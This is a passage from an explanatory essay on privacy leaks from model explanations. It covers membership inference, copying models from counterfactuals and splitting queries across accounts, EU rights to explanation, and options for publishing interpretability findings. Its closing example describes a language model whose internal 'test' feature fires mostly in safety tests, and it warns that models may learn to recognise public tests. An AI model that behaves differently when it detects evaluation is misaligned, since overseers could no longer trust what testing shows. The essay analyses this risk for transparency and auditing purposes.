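A service that returns both predictions and explanations has to protect both. MemGuard, a defence against membership inference, adds misleading noise to a model's probabilities but leaves explanations unchanged. Liu and colleagues' attack still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against it, where guessing would give 0.5, though MemGuard roughly halved the share of training images the attack found at a low false-positive rate.

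Oksuz and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the unprotected heat maps. That is plausible, but a version of the attack that didn't use explanations also did well when the service had no defence. The reported results don't show how that version would have performed against MemGuard, so it is unclear how much the heat maps contributed.

Limiting queries works best against attacks that need many of them, such as MEGEX, which used 2.5 million. But one exact counterfactual can be enough to copy a linear credit scorer. Even for the neural network in the credit experiment, 50 ordinary counterfactuals were enough to produce a copy that agreed with the original more than 80 percent of the time. A bank could not distinguish one such request from an honest applicant's.

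Attackers can also split their queries across accounts. The accounts that Anthropic traced to three Chinese companies averaged fewer than 700 exchanges with Claude each. Tools such as PRADA check queries for patterns as well as counting them, but they have less data to analyze when each account sends only a few queries.

Query limits don't protect an applicant whose report has already leaked. Oksuz and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures for stored reports, including encryption, logs of who opened them, and deletion after a set period. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends giving different users different levels of access to explanations. These measures are sensible, but an applicant can still post their own report online. The bank could warn them that the numbers may reveal their income, or give the main reasons in words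 instead.

### The duty to explain

A lender in the European Union can't solve the problem by explaining nothing. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22). The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had given a poor score to someone who wanted a mobile phone contract. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken data protection law by giving the customer neither "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor adequate reasons for withholding it. A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what the agency should disclose.

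The Court answered that it must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Handing over a complex formula would not meet this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

A company can still object that an explanation would expose a trade secret, but it then has to give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The law firm Stibbe, in *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”*, describes this as a new right for courts and authorities to obtain such information. According to the data protection site datenschutz notizen, the CJEU ruling also makes an Austrian restriction on access unlawful.

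The bank might satisfy the ruling without disclosing its weights by telling the applicant that debt counted most heavily against them, and that an application with debts of £13,000 would have succeeded. This gives the applicant a usable target, but it also reveals one important feature and an approximate point near the boundary to anyone trying to copy the model. A copier who collects enough of these letters will still learn the rule.

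Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. If an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make an important decision about someone, that person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act treats most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

It is unclear when people can start relying on Article 86. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. On a literal reading,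 Article 86 already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until 2 December 2027. The data protection duty in the Dun & Bradstreet case applies in the meantime.

Both rights concern decisions about individuals, so neither requires a developer to publish a chatbot's activations or a dictionary of its internal features. Developers of large models are therefore much freer to choose what to release.

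### Options for large models

Oksuz and colleagues mostly reviewed defences for classifiers. The options below are proposals for reducing leakage from language models, and some are already common practice, but their privacy benefits remain largely untested.

Publishing averages instead of individual results removes most personal information, but comparing successive averages can reveal it again. Suppose a developer reports that an internal feature was active in 50 percent of 100 users' conversations. One user withdraws, and the next report gives 49 percent of the remaining 99. Anyone who knows who withdrew can work out that the feature was active in that person's conversation. If the feature represents a medical condition, the two percentages reveal that the person's conversation involved the condition, and that the person may have it.

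Differential privacy adds little error here. One person can change a percentage based on 1,000 people by at most a tenth of a point, so with an ε of 1, the standard method adds noise of about that size, which is too small for a reader to notice on a chart. The noise needed grows with the number of results published about the same people. By the simplest accounting, 100 such percentages would each need noise of about 10 points for the same overall protection.

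Developers can avoid exposing users by taking examples from public text, as He and colleagues do with web pages for their feature dictionaries. But web pages may not contain what matters most in private use. For example, a feature that responds when someone confides in a chatbot about an abusive partner might rarely activate on educational websites. Developers can write examples for such cases, but these only illustrate a finding and don't prove that it holds in real conversations.

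Delaying publication helps when a finding needs to stay secret only until a company fixes a weakness, as when Carlini and colleagues warned OpenAI and Google about their attack before publishing it. The delay has to end on a fixed date, or the company can use it to bury the finding. Delay is much less useful for personal data, since a medical history in somebody's prompt will still be sensitive in five years.

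Auditors can also study sensitive data without taking it away. Statistics offices let approved researchers analyse confidential records in secure rooms, and staff check the results before releasing them. An AI company could do the same with activations, or provide software that runs an auditor's test on the company's computers and returns only the result. Someone would still have to check the output, because a badly designed or dishonest test could return private text.

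If the company does the checking, it can see what the auditor is investigating and may be tempted to block awkward results. An independent checker reduces this risk but is another possible source of leaks. Readers outside the room can't repeat the analysis, which was also a problem with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Letting a second team into the secure room to run the same tests on the same data can partly solve this problem.

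### One finding in three forms

Suppose a developer discovers that an internal feature labelled "this is a test" is active in 62 percent of 1,000 safety tests, but only 4 percent of 1,000 real conversations. The model itself hardly ever mentions being tested. The developer could publish this finding as a chart, as a list of related features, or as the activations behind it:

| Form | Amount of data | What it could give away | What readers can check |
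|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of two percentages | About 13 bits | Almost nothing | Whether the conclusion follows from the percentages |
| List of 20 features, with labels and sample passages | A few pages | Whatever is in the passages | Whether the labels fit the passages |
| Activations from one layer | About 8 gigabytes | The model's width, and the full text for anyone who can run the model | Whether another feature explains the result better |

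The last row assumes an average of 500 tokens per conversation and 4,096 activations per token, stored at 16 bits each.

The chart is safe to publish but requires the most trust. The feature might actually respond to numbered instructions, which are common in safety tests and rare in ordinary conversation, and a reader couldn't tell from the chart. The list might make a reader suspect this if "numbered instructions" and "exam question" also appear on it. A researcher with the activations could compare tests and conversations that use the same format and see whether the difference disappears.

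The developer can choose the listed passages from public text so that the list exposes no users. The activations are harder to make safe. Leaving out activations from real conversations would protect users, but the rest would still reveal the safety tests, and future models might learn to recognise any test that becomes public.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should decide what to disclose by asking who will read it and what those readers have to decide. Their advice is about company reports in general, but it suits this case. A policymaker who wants to know whether safety tests can be trusted may need only the chart and an independent auditor's opinion of it. Researchers who study how models recognise tests would get more from the list, along with activations for prompts that the developer no longer uses as tests. The auditor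 needs the original activations for both groups of texts, and can examine them in a secure room.
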